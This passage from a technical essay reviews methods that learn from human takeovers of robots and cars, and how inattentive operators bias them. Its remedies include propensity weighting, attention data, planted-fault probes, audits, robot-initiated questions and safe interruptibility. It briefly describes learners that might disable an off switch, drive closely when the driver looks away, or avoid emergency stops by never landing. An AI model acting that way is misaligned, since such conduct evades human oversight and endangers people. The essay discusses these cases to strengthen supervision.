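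Korkmaz and Bıyık compared MILE with HG-DAgger, RLIF, IWR and Sirius on *Lunar Lander* and three simulated robot-arm tasks. With similar numbers of takeovers for every method, MILE came first or tied for first on all four tasks. In a longer test on two of the arm tasks, it matched the simulated expert's success rate within ten rounds and then surpassed it. But the simulated operators used MILE's own formula to decide when to take over, so MILE's model of them was correct from the start.

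The results with people are more informative. A real robot arm had to put an octagonal block through the matching hole in a box, starting from a policy that couldn't do it. MILE reached 80% success after four rounds of three runs each, while the imitation methods made little progress. In a further study, ten people supervised the same task, and MILE predicted their takeovers better than either a neural network trained on earlier rounds or a rule that always predicted silence. People took over about 30–40% of the time, so that rule would have been right more often than not. However, they had just watched three runs of the robot and had good reason to pay attention.

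### The missing variable

In *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback*, Bıyık describes silence as implicit positive feedback from a person "who is present and able to intervene". MILE's formula assumes this condition holds. It has no variable for whether the person is watching, so it can account for an inattentive driver's silence only through its other variables.

Suppose the driver from the earlier example reads messages half of the time and so takes over on 45% of tight passes instead of 90%. The model can fit the 45% with an estimate that the driver is only 2.4 times as likely to choose the wider gap, instead of ten times, which weakens the policy's preference for leaving room. It can also fit the 45% with an estimate that the driver expected the tight pass only 38% of the time, which is also wrong but doesn't change the policy. The log doesn't determine which estimate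 training will produce, for the same reason that a log alone can't separate preferences from mistakes.

A third explanation would be greater effort, with η at 2.43 instead of 1. MILE cannot estimate this change because engineers set η by hand for each task. The values ranged from 3 for the lander to 150 for pressing a button, partly because log-probabilities vary in scale between tasks. In simulation, Korkmaz and Bıyık tuned η to keep takeovers below 30%.

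Even a learned η would be a poor substitute for attention. If the car is about to clip a mirror and the driver is 1,000 times as likely to steer away, the model with η at 2.43 predicts a takeover almost every time. A driver who is reading half of the time will still miss half of these cases. Effort matters less as the danger grows, whereas inattention need not. An extra factor w, the probability that the operator is watching, would express the difference:

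P(takeover | s) = w · Φ(…).

When the danger is serious, Φ is close to 1, so the takeover rate levels off at w. A learner could estimate w from that ceiling, but only if it had evidence other than the takeovers that the danger was serious.

MILE also judges each state separately, although Teegavarapu and colleagues found that people tend to take over after progress has stalled. Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge this, and add that they assume people predict the robot accurately. That assumption fits poorly with supervision of reliable machines. In experiments by Victor and colleagues, the drivers who hit an obstacle while looking at it had apparently expected the car to avoid it. A learned mental model could in principle represent such a mistake, so MILE may be better suited to misplaced trust than to a driver reading messages.

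### How search engines handle results nobody saw

Search engines face a similar problem. A user who doesn't click on a result may have rejected it or never scrolled far enough to see it. If the engine treats every unclicked result as irrelevant, it will keep useful pages at the bottom of the list, where few people find them.

Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016), in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, correct for this with inverse-propensity weighting, which divides each click by the estimated probability that the user saw the result. If users look at the tenth result one time in ten, a click there counts as ten clicks. A relevant result that users see with probability p then contributes p × 1/p = 1 on average, wherever it appears. Unclicked results contribute nothing, so the learner doesn't need to interpret them.

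The correction requires p to be above zero for every relevant result and to depend only on information the system has recorded. Joachims and colleagues also allow for mistaken clicks. If users are more likely to click on a relevant result they have seen than on an irrelevant one they have seen, and neither probability depends on the result's position, the method still finds the best ranking with enough data.

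In tests with simulated clicks, more data hardly improved a learner without the correction, but a learner with it approached the performance of one given the relevance of every result. The researchers then tried both on a working search engine for scientific articles. Users' clicks favoured the corrected ranking on 95 queries and the uncorrected one on 60, with 102 ties.

### Weighting takeovers by the catch rate

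For a supervised machine, a takeover corresponds to a click and the catch rate to the probability of being seen. At a catch rate of 0.25, each takeover counts four times, once for itself and three times for those the operator missed. In the time-gap model, where the learner balances speed against takeovers, the expected cost becomes

km + (c/ĉ) exp(−m/τ),

where ĉ is the estimated catch rate. The best gap is m* = τ ln(c/(ĉkτ)). With a correct estimate, c cancels and the gap returns to 1.50 seconds, as before.

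An estimate that is twice the true catch rate makes the gap too short by τ ln 2, or 0.35 seconds, and an estimate that is half the true rate makes it too long by the same amount, whatever the true rate is. Joachims and colleagues found that overestimating small probabilities was tolerable in search, while underestimating them could do harm by giving a few clicks enormous weights. For a vehicle, an overestimate reduces the safety margin, so engineers have reason to prefer a slightly low estimate.

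Large weights remain a problem, however. The table assumes 1,000 independent encounters, of which 5% on average warrant a takeover, and a known catch rate:

| Catch rate | Average takeovers in the log | Weight of each | Estimated number due, with standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 1 | 50 ± 7 |
| 0.25 | 12.5 | 4 | 50 ± 14 |
| 0.05 | 2.5 | 20 | 50 ± 32 |

In the bottom row, about one log in twelve contains no takeovers, so the corrected estimate is zero. Joachims and colleagues reduce such noise by *clipping*, which raises any probability below a chosen minimum to that minimum. If engineers clip catch rates at 0.2, no takeover counts more than five times. This makes the estimate steadier but leaves in part of the error that the weights were supposed to remove. With a driver who really catches 5%, the car ends up with a gap of 0.80 seconds.

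Weighting takeovers doesn't help if the operator never reacts to a certain kind of danger, because there are no takeovers to weight. Using one average rate for all situations doesn't work either, as the example of cars and motorcycles showed. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* notes that a human supervisor might be very strict in safety-critical states and much less strict elsewhere.

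Unnecessary takeovers require a further correction. *When Inverse Propensity Scoring does not Work* (2020) studies users who click on highly ranked results because they trust the search engine, even when the results don't suit them. It proves that dividing by a probability cannot in general remove this bias, and proposes a correction that also subtracts something. The equivalent for takeovers would be to score each encounter as

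(T − f) / (c − f),

where T is 1 for a takeover and 0 for silence, and f is the rate of unnecessary takeovers. With c at 0.25 and f at 0.05, a takeover costs 4.75 and a silence earns a credit of 0.25. Dividing by c alone would leave the gap at 1.39 seconds. Silence does count as approval here, but the two rates determine how much.

### Where would the catch rate come from?

Joachims and colleagues measured how often users look at each position by swapping results between positions. If the same result receives 40% as many clicks in fifth place as in first, users presumably look at fifth place 40% as often. This method gives only ratios, which are enough for ranking because multiplying every weight by the same number doesn't change the order. A car needs the actual rates because the takeover penalty competes with the value of speed, so an error that doubles all the estimated catch rates shortens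 every gap.

Engineers could try to learn the catch rate from the takeover log itself, but a similar attempt in search research was abandoned. *Feature-Enhanced Network with Hybrid Debiasing Strategies for Unbiased Learning to Rank* (2023) describes using clicks from a real search engine to jointly estimate the ranking and each result's chance of being seen. The estimated chances did not decrease further down the page, which is implausible. The researchers suspected that invalid clicks, malicious activity and other biases had mixed with the effect of position, and they went back to a simpler estimate based on the share of clicks at each position. A takeover log also mixes several causes, including comfort, impatience and danger.

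A good estimate can also go out of date. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) presents experiments showing that people's praise and criticism of an action depend on the learner's current behaviour as well as the behaviour they want to teach. Loftin and colleagues cite earlier research in which people gave less feedback over time but more when the learner made mistakes. If takeovers follow the same pattern, each improvement to a controller could change the catch rate, and engineers would have to measure it again after every major update.

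### Robots that know when someone is watching

Published research appears to contain no method that feeds gaze or driver-monitoring data into learning from takeovers, although a direct record of attention seems an obvious source for these estimates. The closest work concerns people who teach a robot by labelling its actions as good or bad. In *Policy Shaping with Supervisory Attention Driven Exploration* (Kessler Faulkner, Short and Thomaz, 2018), a robot learns to push a cup to a spot at the edge of a table. While someone watches, it uses about half of its moves to try actions the person has not yet seen, and when nobody is watching, it favours actions that have already received approval.

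In simulation, with a teacher who watched 20 of the 100 attempts, this method collected 44% more reward over training than ordinary policy shaping. With constant attention, the advantage was only 6%. A study with ten people and a real robot found no significant difference. The researchers fixed the periods of attention in advance and asked participants to sit behind a curtain between them, so the robot never sensed attention itself. The method uses attention to decide when to experiment, not to interpret silence.

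In a follow-up, *Active Attention-Modified Policy Shaping*, Kessler Faulkner, Gutierrez and colleagues (2019) point out that earlier methods treated missing feedback the same way whether the teacher was absent or was watching and chose not to respond. Their robot calls for attention when it has not yet learned an approved action, but waits a minimum time between requests. Twelve people taught it while copying words by hand. They copied 77.5% more than with the earlier method and gave 48.5% less feedback, and the robot performed no worse.

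Gaze does help robots learn in other ways. *GazeAct* (2026) records where people look while they control a robot remotely, and trains the policy to attend to the same parts of the image. Real gaze produced higher success rates than artificial substitutes on every task. *AEGIS* (2025) trains an attention network on the eye movements of people driving in virtual reality, and *Gaze2Act* (2026) lets a user's gaze guide a robot while it works. These methods use gaze to identify what matters in a scene, rather than whether someone's silence meant approval. Recording equipment can also change where people look. In *Where Do Humans Look When Demonstrating to Robots?* (2025), more restrictive devices shifted people's gaze towards checking their control of the robot.

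Vehicle data has a similar gap. *Improving While Deployed* (2026) trains a driving model on recordings of 11,162 takeovers in China, each running from 30 seconds before the takeover to 30 seconds after. The recordings include the car's plans and the human corrections. Since a takeover triggers the recording, a danger the driver missed would leave no example in the data.

### What gaze could and could not correct

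Knowing when the driver was watching would partly solve the problem of repeated silences. In the earlier example, where the driver watched on only one drive in three, ten silences on one drive left the learner 92.5% confident that a narrow gap was acceptable. If the learner had a perfect record of the driver's attention, ten silences on a watched drive would make it almost certain that the gap was acceptable, while silences on unwatched drives would leave its confidence at 90%.

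That near-certainty assumes a watching driver judges each pass afresh. Suppose instead that 28% of watching drivers trust the car so much that they never react to this kind of gap. The 28% is the crash rate from Victor and colleagues' experiments, used here only as an illustration. Ten silences from a watching driver then bring the learner's confidence to 96%, and further silences on that drive never take it above 97%.

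Attention data would also only partly correct the weights. For the earlier operator who looked at 80% of dangerous moments but caught only 52% of them, the time-gap model settles at 1.17 seconds without correction. If engineers divide by the 80% that a camera can measure, the gap grows to 1.28 seconds, which recovers about a third of the lost margin.

Engineers would also have to measure how often the operator looks during comparable encounters, including those without a takeover. Operators are usually looking when they take over, so dividing each takeover by the operator's attention at that instant would change almost nothing. The policy should not receive the gaze data, because a learner penalised only for takeovers could learn that driving closely while the driver looks away draws fewer penalties. In the time-gap model, with catch rates of 0.9 for a watching driver and 0.05 for a distracted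 one, it would keep a gap of 1.45 seconds in the first case and none in the second.

Research on monitoring supports some of these doubts. *Driver-WM* (2026) argues that a monitoring system can detect whether a driver is attentive but cannot predict how they will respond to the car's next manoeuvre. In *When Context Dominates* (2026), hazard type was the main influence on how drivers took over, and drivers could seem to perform adequately while under high mental load.

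Attention also depends on what the machine is doing. *Attune* (2026) studied people watching video from several robots and found that their gaze became passive when they could not tell what a robot was trying to do. One participant felt bored when a robot got stuck and paid attention again when it seemed to discover a new object. A stuck robot may need help, so an operator's average attention could overstate how often they catch that kind of failure.

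### The cost of watching the operator

Better estimates of readiness tend to require more intrusive recording. *Driver-Net* (2025) uses three cameras in a driving simulator to film the driver's head, the hands from over the shoulder, and the whole body along with any handheld device. A fleet could reduce the intrusion by processing the video inside the vehicle and keeping only a number, such as the share of each encounter that the driver spent looking at the road. Engineers would then have no footage to check whether the system had mistaken sunglasses or a lowered head for inattention.

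Asking for consent respects drivers' privacy, but it can bias the estimate. *Evaluating Driver Perceptions of Integrated Safety Monitoring Systems for Alcohol Impairment* (2025) found that people who worried more about their own driving tended to accept monitoring more readily, as did better-informed people. Its survey concerned systems that detect drinking and distraction, so it doesn't establish how many drivers would let a company train a controller on the recordings. But it gives reason to expect that drivers who share video, as openpilot's users can choose to do, differ from those who refuse. If the volunteers catch half of the dangerous moments and everyone else catches a quarter, weights based on the volunteers will leave the gap 0.35 seconds too short when the controller learns from the other drivers.

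## Can silence be tested, or replaced by better evidence?

Engineers can measure an operator's catch rate directly by planting faults and counting how many the operator catches. A planted event with a known right response is called a *probe*. Airports use probes to test the screeners who search X-ray images of baggage for weapons. Real bombs and guns are so rare in cabin bags that a year without an alarm shows almost nothing about whether a screener would spot one.

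*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) describes the procedure. A computer merges a recorded X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife with the image of a real passenger's bag. The screener either reports the threat or lets the bag through, and then gets feedback. The hit rate, which is the share of planted threats that a screener reports, corresponds to the catch rate. Under EU rules, screeners who fall below a minimum hit rate must retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

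Hit rates are typically 80–90%, and they averaged 88% at the European airport that Riz à Porta and colleagues studied. To find out how far such figures can be trusted, the researchers asked 51 screeners to rate 600 of the airport's planted images. The screeners judged 34% unrealistic, because the threat seemed to pass through another object, lay at an odd angle, or sat where no attacker would put it. The share was 65% for threats projected onto loose items in a tray and 8% for those projected into bags. Unrealistic images should be easier to spot, so the researchers expect the hit rate to overstate how often screeners detect real threats.

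The ratings also limit how much unrealistic images could have raised the 88% detection rate. Even if screeners caught every unrealistic image, they must have caught about 82% of the rest to reach 88% overall. But a realistic image may still be easier to find than a weapon hidden by someone determined to get it through. Screeners who do well on planted threats also do better in a certification test, so Riz à Porta and colleagues are more confident about comparisons between screeners than about the absolute rate, which a controller needs to weigh takeovers against speed.

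A modest number of probes can give a useful estimate of the catch rate. If an operator catches 30 of 40 probes, the estimated rate is 75%, with a 95% interval of about 60% to 86%. Suppose engineers then divide the takeover penalty in the time-gap model by 0.75. The car's gap is 0.11 seconds too short if the true rate is 60%, and 0.07 seconds too long if it is 86%. Without any correction, the gap would be 0.14 seconds too short at a true rate of 75% and 0.26 seconds too short at 60%.

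The interval is valid only if the 40 results are independent. Ten probes in one afternoon mostly measure the operator's attention that afternoon, so engineers would have to spread the probes over many shifts. They would also need a separate set of probes for each kind of fault that operators might overlook. At one probe an hour, 40 for cars and 40 for motorcycles would take two working weeks.

### Probes in a moving machine

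Unlike a projected image of a gun, a fault planted in a car's steering moves the car. Engineers call this technique fault injection. BSI (2023), the British standards body, defines it as deliberately inserting faults to observe how the safety driver or the driving system responds. AVSC (2019), an industry group for self-driving safety, recommends it for training test drivers on closed courses and suggests simulators for the riskier scenarios. It also says that fault-injection evaluations should never take place on public roads.

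*Systems and methods for injecting faults into an autonomy system* (2023), a patent assigned to the self-driving developer Woven Planet North America, takes the opposite view. Software in the test vehicle waits for preset conditions, such as a certain place, speed, type of weather or level of driver experience. It then alters data passed between parts of the driving system, such as the planned path or the steering command. In one example, the car drifts across the centre line, and the software records how long the safety driver or an automatic system takes to respond. The patent argues that tests on real roads give a more reliable picture than staged ones. TuSimple's *Fault Injection Tool for Safety Driver Training* (2025), a patent application from a self-driving truck company, also measures safety drivers' reaction times to planted faults. These documents show that the companies have considered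 such tests, but not whether they have run them in traffic.

The argument for realism is good, because a driver who comes to a closed course for fault training expects faults. But an operator with a catch rate of 75% will miss ten of 40 planted faults, and the car must be able to recover safely from each of those by itself. That restricts engineers to mild faults, such as a drift of 30 centimetres on an empty road with a second controller ready to correct it. An attentive driver might reasonably leave so small a drift alone, in which case the test doesn't measure the catch rate. And a driver's response to a harmless drift may reveal little about their response to a pedestrian.

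Remote supervision makes realistic probes much easier. According to *Attune*, remote operators of delivery robots and of robots in hazardous places watch camera feeds for long periods or respond to alerts. Engineers could replace part of a feed with a recording of a fault while the real robot stands still. The main drawback is the robot's lost time. For operators who respond only to alerts, however, the probe would have to include an alert, so it would measure how they respond to alerts rather than how they monitor the feed.

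Probes also change how operators watch, and airports intend this effect. People are more likely to miss a target when targets are rare. Planted threats make targets more common, and frequent feedback may improve motivation. The 88% is therefore the hit rate of people who regularly encounter planted threats. If a driver catches 75% of faults while probes continue and 50% after they stop, a correction based on 75% will leave the gap 0.20 seconds too short. A fleet would therefore have to keep probing at a steady rate for as long as its controller learned from the takeovers.

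Probes can also have unwelcome effects. Riz à Porta and colleagues worry that screeners may look for the flaws in planted images instead of for weapons, and a driver could similarly learn to recognise planted drifts by feel. Drivers who expect tests may also interrupt acceptable passes more often. Engineers must keep responses to probes out of the training data, or the learner will be penalised for faults it did not cause.

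### Auditing the silent stretches

Reviewers can audit silence without disturbing the operator. They watch recordings of a random sample of silent stretches and decide whether an attentive operator would have taken over. If they find no faults in 300 stretches, they can be 95% confident that the fault rate among all silent stretches is below about 1%, because a 1% rate would produce a sample with no faults only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). At ten seconds each, 300 stretches take 50 minutes to watch.

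Even if only 1% of silent stretches contain a fault, the operator may be missing a large share of the faults. Suppose the operator takes over in 2% of stretches, always with good reason, and 1% of the silent stretches contain a fault. The operator has then caught only about two-thirds of the faults. To show a catch rate of at least 90%, reviewers would need to check about 1,300 silent stretches and find no faults, and they would need more stretches if faults were rarer. They can reduce the work by sampling the tightest passes more heavily and correcting for this afterwards.

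These figures assume that reviewers miss nothing. If they notice only half of the faults, a clean sample of 300 shows a fault rate below 2%, not 1%. Reviewing hours of uneventful video is dull, like supervising a reliable car. But reviewers can pause, replay and measure, and engineers can test them by adding recordings of known faults to the sample, which puts nobody at risk. Written limits would also help, because a reviewer who has watched a thousand tight passes may see them as normal.

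AVSC recommends a narrower review, in which companies whose driver-monitoring systems give no live warnings periodically check trip data to see how well drivers watched the road. Reviewers could also judge the car's behaviour on the same trips, and their verdicts would then be training data. A reviewer can reject a pass even if the car hit nothing, whereas a label based on outcomes would approve every stretch of driving that ended without a crash.

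### Letting the machine ask

A robot can also ask for an answer instead of relying on silence. In ThriftyDAgger, the robot-gated method of Hoque and colleagues, the supervisor chooses the share of time steps at which the robot may ask for help, which was 1% in the experiments. The software then sets one threshold for risk and one for novelty so that 1% of the states the robot has visited exceed each. It measures novelty by training several policies on different samples of the human's data and checking how much their actions differ.

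To regain control, the robot must meet a stricter rule that requires its risk to be below the median of the states it has visited and its intended action to be close to the human's. A robot that asks for help only when its risk is among the highest 1% must therefore wait until the risk is lower than usual before it continues alone. The rule is meant to make takeovers longer and less frequent, but it also requires evidence that the robot is ready before it gets control back.

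In a simulated task of fitting a ring over a peg, the policy trained with ThriftyDAgger succeeded alone in 73 of 100 trials, compared with 57 for HG-DAgger. In the user study with three robots, the ten participants averaged 9.2 completed tasks with ThriftyDAgger and 5.1 with HG-DAgger, even though they had a second task to do only when using ThriftyDAgger. They also took over less often with ThriftyDAgger. Hoque and colleagues suspect that people struggled to watch three robots at once, which is when questions should help most.

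But the questions concern the task more than the safety margin. A car that squeezes past at 1.2 metres will probably reach its goal, so its estimated risk stays low. A novelty measure is more likely to flag the pass if the demonstrators always left 1.5 metres. However, a threshold based on the robot's own history can shift as its behaviour changes. If tight passes come to make up a fifth of its driving, they cannot all be among the most unusual 1%, and the budget keeps the number of questions steady even as these passes become more common.

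*Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) describes a robot that instead learns from a person's takeovers when to ask for help. The person supervises the first one or two runs and steps in as needed. The software then trains a score that should be high wherever this person would take over. For each state in which the person acted, the target score is −1 for the person's action and +1 for the robot's, provided the two actions differ by more than a tolerance. An update without rewards spreads these values to other steps, as in Proxy Value Propagation. The robot asks for help when its score exceeds the 95th percentile of scores from its past states, and the scores fall as its actions become more like the person's.

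The resulting policy, trained using 2,000 steps of an expert's time in a driving simulator, reached its destination in 82% of test runs, compared with 58% for ThriftyDAgger's policy, 61% for HG-DAgger's and 84% for the expert itself. The expert was a neural network that, in the supervised runs, stepped in whenever its action differed enough from the robot's, so the experiments tested a supervisor whose attention never lapsed. The limitations Cai and colleagues list include the absence of human participants and the assumption that the expert behaves correctly.

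If a human supervisor overlooks short gaps behind motorcycles in those first runs, the robot gets no example of such a gap and has little reason to ask about one. The supervisor afterwards steps in only when asked, so the missing example may never arrive. One remedy is for the robot to ask some questions at random moments, which gives engineers a fair sample of its behaviour while the operator is there to see it, but most of these questions interrupt the operator when nothing is wrong.

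### Approval that someone has to give

Operators could also say explicitly that a pass was acceptable, by pressing a button or answering a question after the drive. These responses can distinguish approval from patience or slowness. When Jiang and colleagues asked their participants to explain themselves after each mission, some of the answers included second thoughts that a takeover log doesn't record. One novice said they could have stepped in sooner, and an experienced participant thought the robot might have corrected itself if they had waited longer.

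Explicit approval is strong evidence only if people withhold it from bad behaviour. Suppose an attentive driver approves 95% of acceptable passes and 10% of unacceptable ones. One approval raises the learner's confidence that a pass was acceptable from 90% to 98.8%. A driver who presses the button out of habit might approve 98% of acceptable passes and 80% of unacceptable ones, in which case one approval raises confidence only to 91.7%. Silence from the driver who catches 30% of unacceptable passes would raise it more, to 92.7%.

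Tesla drivers who nudged the wheel with a knee to clear an alert show what such a habit might look like. Engineers could check for it by occasionally asking the operator about a recorded pass that was plainly too tight. They could also ask less often. At five seconds per answer, approving all 500 passes in a shift would take about 42 minutes, while approving one in 20 would take about two minutes.

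### Measuring the margin itself

Recording a fleet's safety margins makes it possible to detect when they narrow, even if nobody ever takes over. For a car behind another vehicle, two common measures are the time gap and the *time to collision*, which is the distance divided by the speed at which the car is closing in. A car travelling at 20 metres per second, 30 metres behind a vehicle doing 18, has a time gap of 1.5 seconds and a time to collision of 15 seconds.

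Neither measure is enough alone. If both vehicles travel at the same speed, the time to collision is infinite whether they are 30 metres apart or 7, so a fleet that recorded only time to collision would miss a car that had learned to tailgate. The time gap would show the tailgating, but not whether the car is about to hit a stationary obstacle. Robots need other measures, such as the smallest distance between a moving arm and anything it could knock over.

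In the time-gap model, halving the catch rate shortened the gap by 0.35 seconds with no lasting change in recorded takeovers. If gaps vary between encounters with a standard deviation of half a second, measuring them directly in about 32 independent encounters with each software version would give an 80% chance of detecting this reduction.

Even with measurements, someone has to choose how large the margin should be, and a limit that suits a motorway may make a car useless in a narrow street. Also, if the car fails to detect a cyclist and calculates the gap from the same faulty data, its record will show a comfortable margin. A separate sensor or an audit of the video would reduce this risk.

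### Quick to widen, slow to narrow

Takeovers are much stronger evidence than silence, so a controller could widen its margin after a single takeover but narrow it only after positive evidence, such as an explicit approval or a clean audit. Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2024), in *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*, use a rule of this shape for a robot's uncertainty. Their robot places an interval around each action it intends to take and asks for help when the interval becomes wide. Whenever a human supplies an action, the software changes the interval's size q to

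q + (γ/p)(err − α),

where err is 1 if the human's action fell outside the interval and 0 if it fell inside, α is the share of misses the engineers will tolerate, γ is a step size, and p is the probability of receiving a human action at that moment. With α at 0.1, a miss widens the interval nine times as much as a hit narrows it. When the human supplies nothing, q stays the same, so silence has no effect.

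Zhao and colleagues prove that the share of misses approaches α in the long run, but note that real robots work for a limited time. In their experiments, an expert taught a robot arm to wipe along a straight line, then switched to a zigzag. The robot's uncertainty rose, and it asked for more help than a comparison method did. The rule needs a value for p, which is easier to supply when the robot asks for help than when the human decides whether to step in. Rare feedback can also make the robot overcautious. In tests on share prices, where the true value arrived only 10% of the time, dividing by p produced much wider intervals when the step size was large.

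A similar rule could set a car's following gap. Suppose a person judges a random selection of encounters. Each "too close" widens the gap by 0.095 seconds, and each "fine" narrows it by 0.005 seconds. These changes balance when 5% of the judgments are "too close", which happens at a gap of 1.50 seconds in the time-gap model. If the person judges fewer encounters, the car learns more slowly but settles around the same gap.

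Suppose instead that every silence counts as "fine" and the driver has a catch rate of 0.25. The changes balance when recorded takeovers are 5% of encounters, so 20% of encounters are actually too close and the gap narrows to 0.80 seconds, the same as before. A large penalty for takeovers doesn't prevent this, because the driver's silence when inattentive still counts as approval.

If silence doesn't count as approval, the gap can become too wide. One needless takeover takes 19 approvals to undo, and without any approvals the gap can only grow. With a fully attentive driver, it would then go from 1.50 to about 2.67 seconds over 1,000 encounters, or from 30 to 53 metres at 72 km/h. The model's cost per encounter would rise from 0.20 to 0.27, nearly the 0.28 that results when silence counts as approval and the driver misses three-quarters of the due takeovers. However, almost all of the 0.27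 comes from delay, whereas most of the 0.28 comes from danger. RIFT's fixed reference policy restrains widening of the gap as well as narrowing.

### Should takeovers teach the machine anything?

All these corrections are meant to improve what a controller learns from its supervision. Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, argue that interruptions should not influence what the controller learns at all. In their example, a robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes inside a warehouse and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, a person has to shut the robot down and bring it in, so it earns nothing. The average reward for going outside drops to 0.5, and the robot learns to stay indoors, which nobody intended to teach it. A learner might even learn to disable the off switch.

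Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change to the robot's policy, not as part of the task. A robot is safely interruptible if, after any number of interruptions, it still learns to act as though nobody will interrupt it again. Some common algorithms, including Q-learning, already have this property. Q-learning updates an action's value using the best action available in the next state, even if a human forced the robot to take a different one. Sarsa, another standard algorithm, uses the action the robot actually took next, so interruptions lower the value of the actions that led to them. Orseau and Armstrong fix this by substituting an action drawn from the robot's own policy. Their proofs require that interruptions leave the robot enough freedom to keep exploring.

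RLIF does the reverse, since takeovers are its only source of reward. Orseau and Armstrong want to prevent behavior like that of the lander that avoided emergency stops by never landing. But they assume the reward is already correct, whereas engineers often use takeovers because they can't write down everything a good driver cares about. In the time-gap model, a learner that ignored takeovers would consider only the penalty for delay, and would choose a gap of zero.

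The disagreement therefore depends on how much of the safety margin the reward already contains. If a sensor could penalise every encounter that warranted a takeover, the car would keep a 1.50-second gap at any catch rate and could safely ignore both the driver's takeovers and the silences. Until such a sensor exists, the learner could ignore takeovers while engineers used them to revise the reward between rounds of training, but the engineers would still have to decide what a silence meant.

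Deleting data is no substitute for better evidence. Orseau and Armstrong warn in a footnote that removing interrupted runs is also likely to bias the learner. Discarding silence has drawbacks too, but *Easy-IIL* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) still does it by giving zero training weight to everything the learner did by itself.

The table sets out what each correction requires and which reasons for an operator's silence it can deal with.

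| Correction | What it needs | Causes of silence it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Probes | Planted faults that are safe but realistic, repeated for as long as the controller learns | Not looking, not noticing, not deciding to act and acting too late, combined in one rate |
| Audits | Recordings, and reviewers who miss little | Any cause, but only after the event |
| ThriftyDAgger's questions | Good estimates of risk and novelty, and an operator free to answer | Not looking or not noticing, when the robot itself detects a problem |
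| Adaptive Intervention Mechanism | An attentive supervisor during the first runs | Not looking later on, except at faults the supervisor overlooked at the start |
| Explicit approval | Considered answers, with occasional tests for habit | Finding a takeover too much effort, or waiting for the machine to recover |
| Direct measurement of the margin | A sensor that detects the obstacle, and a limit that someone has chosen | Any cause, including a driver who has got used to smaller gaps |
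| Asymmetric updating | A source of positive evidence, and tolerance for delay | Any cause, because silence no longer narrows the margin |
| Safe interruptibility | A reward that already includes the margin | Any cause, because neither takeovers nor silence affect what the machine learns |
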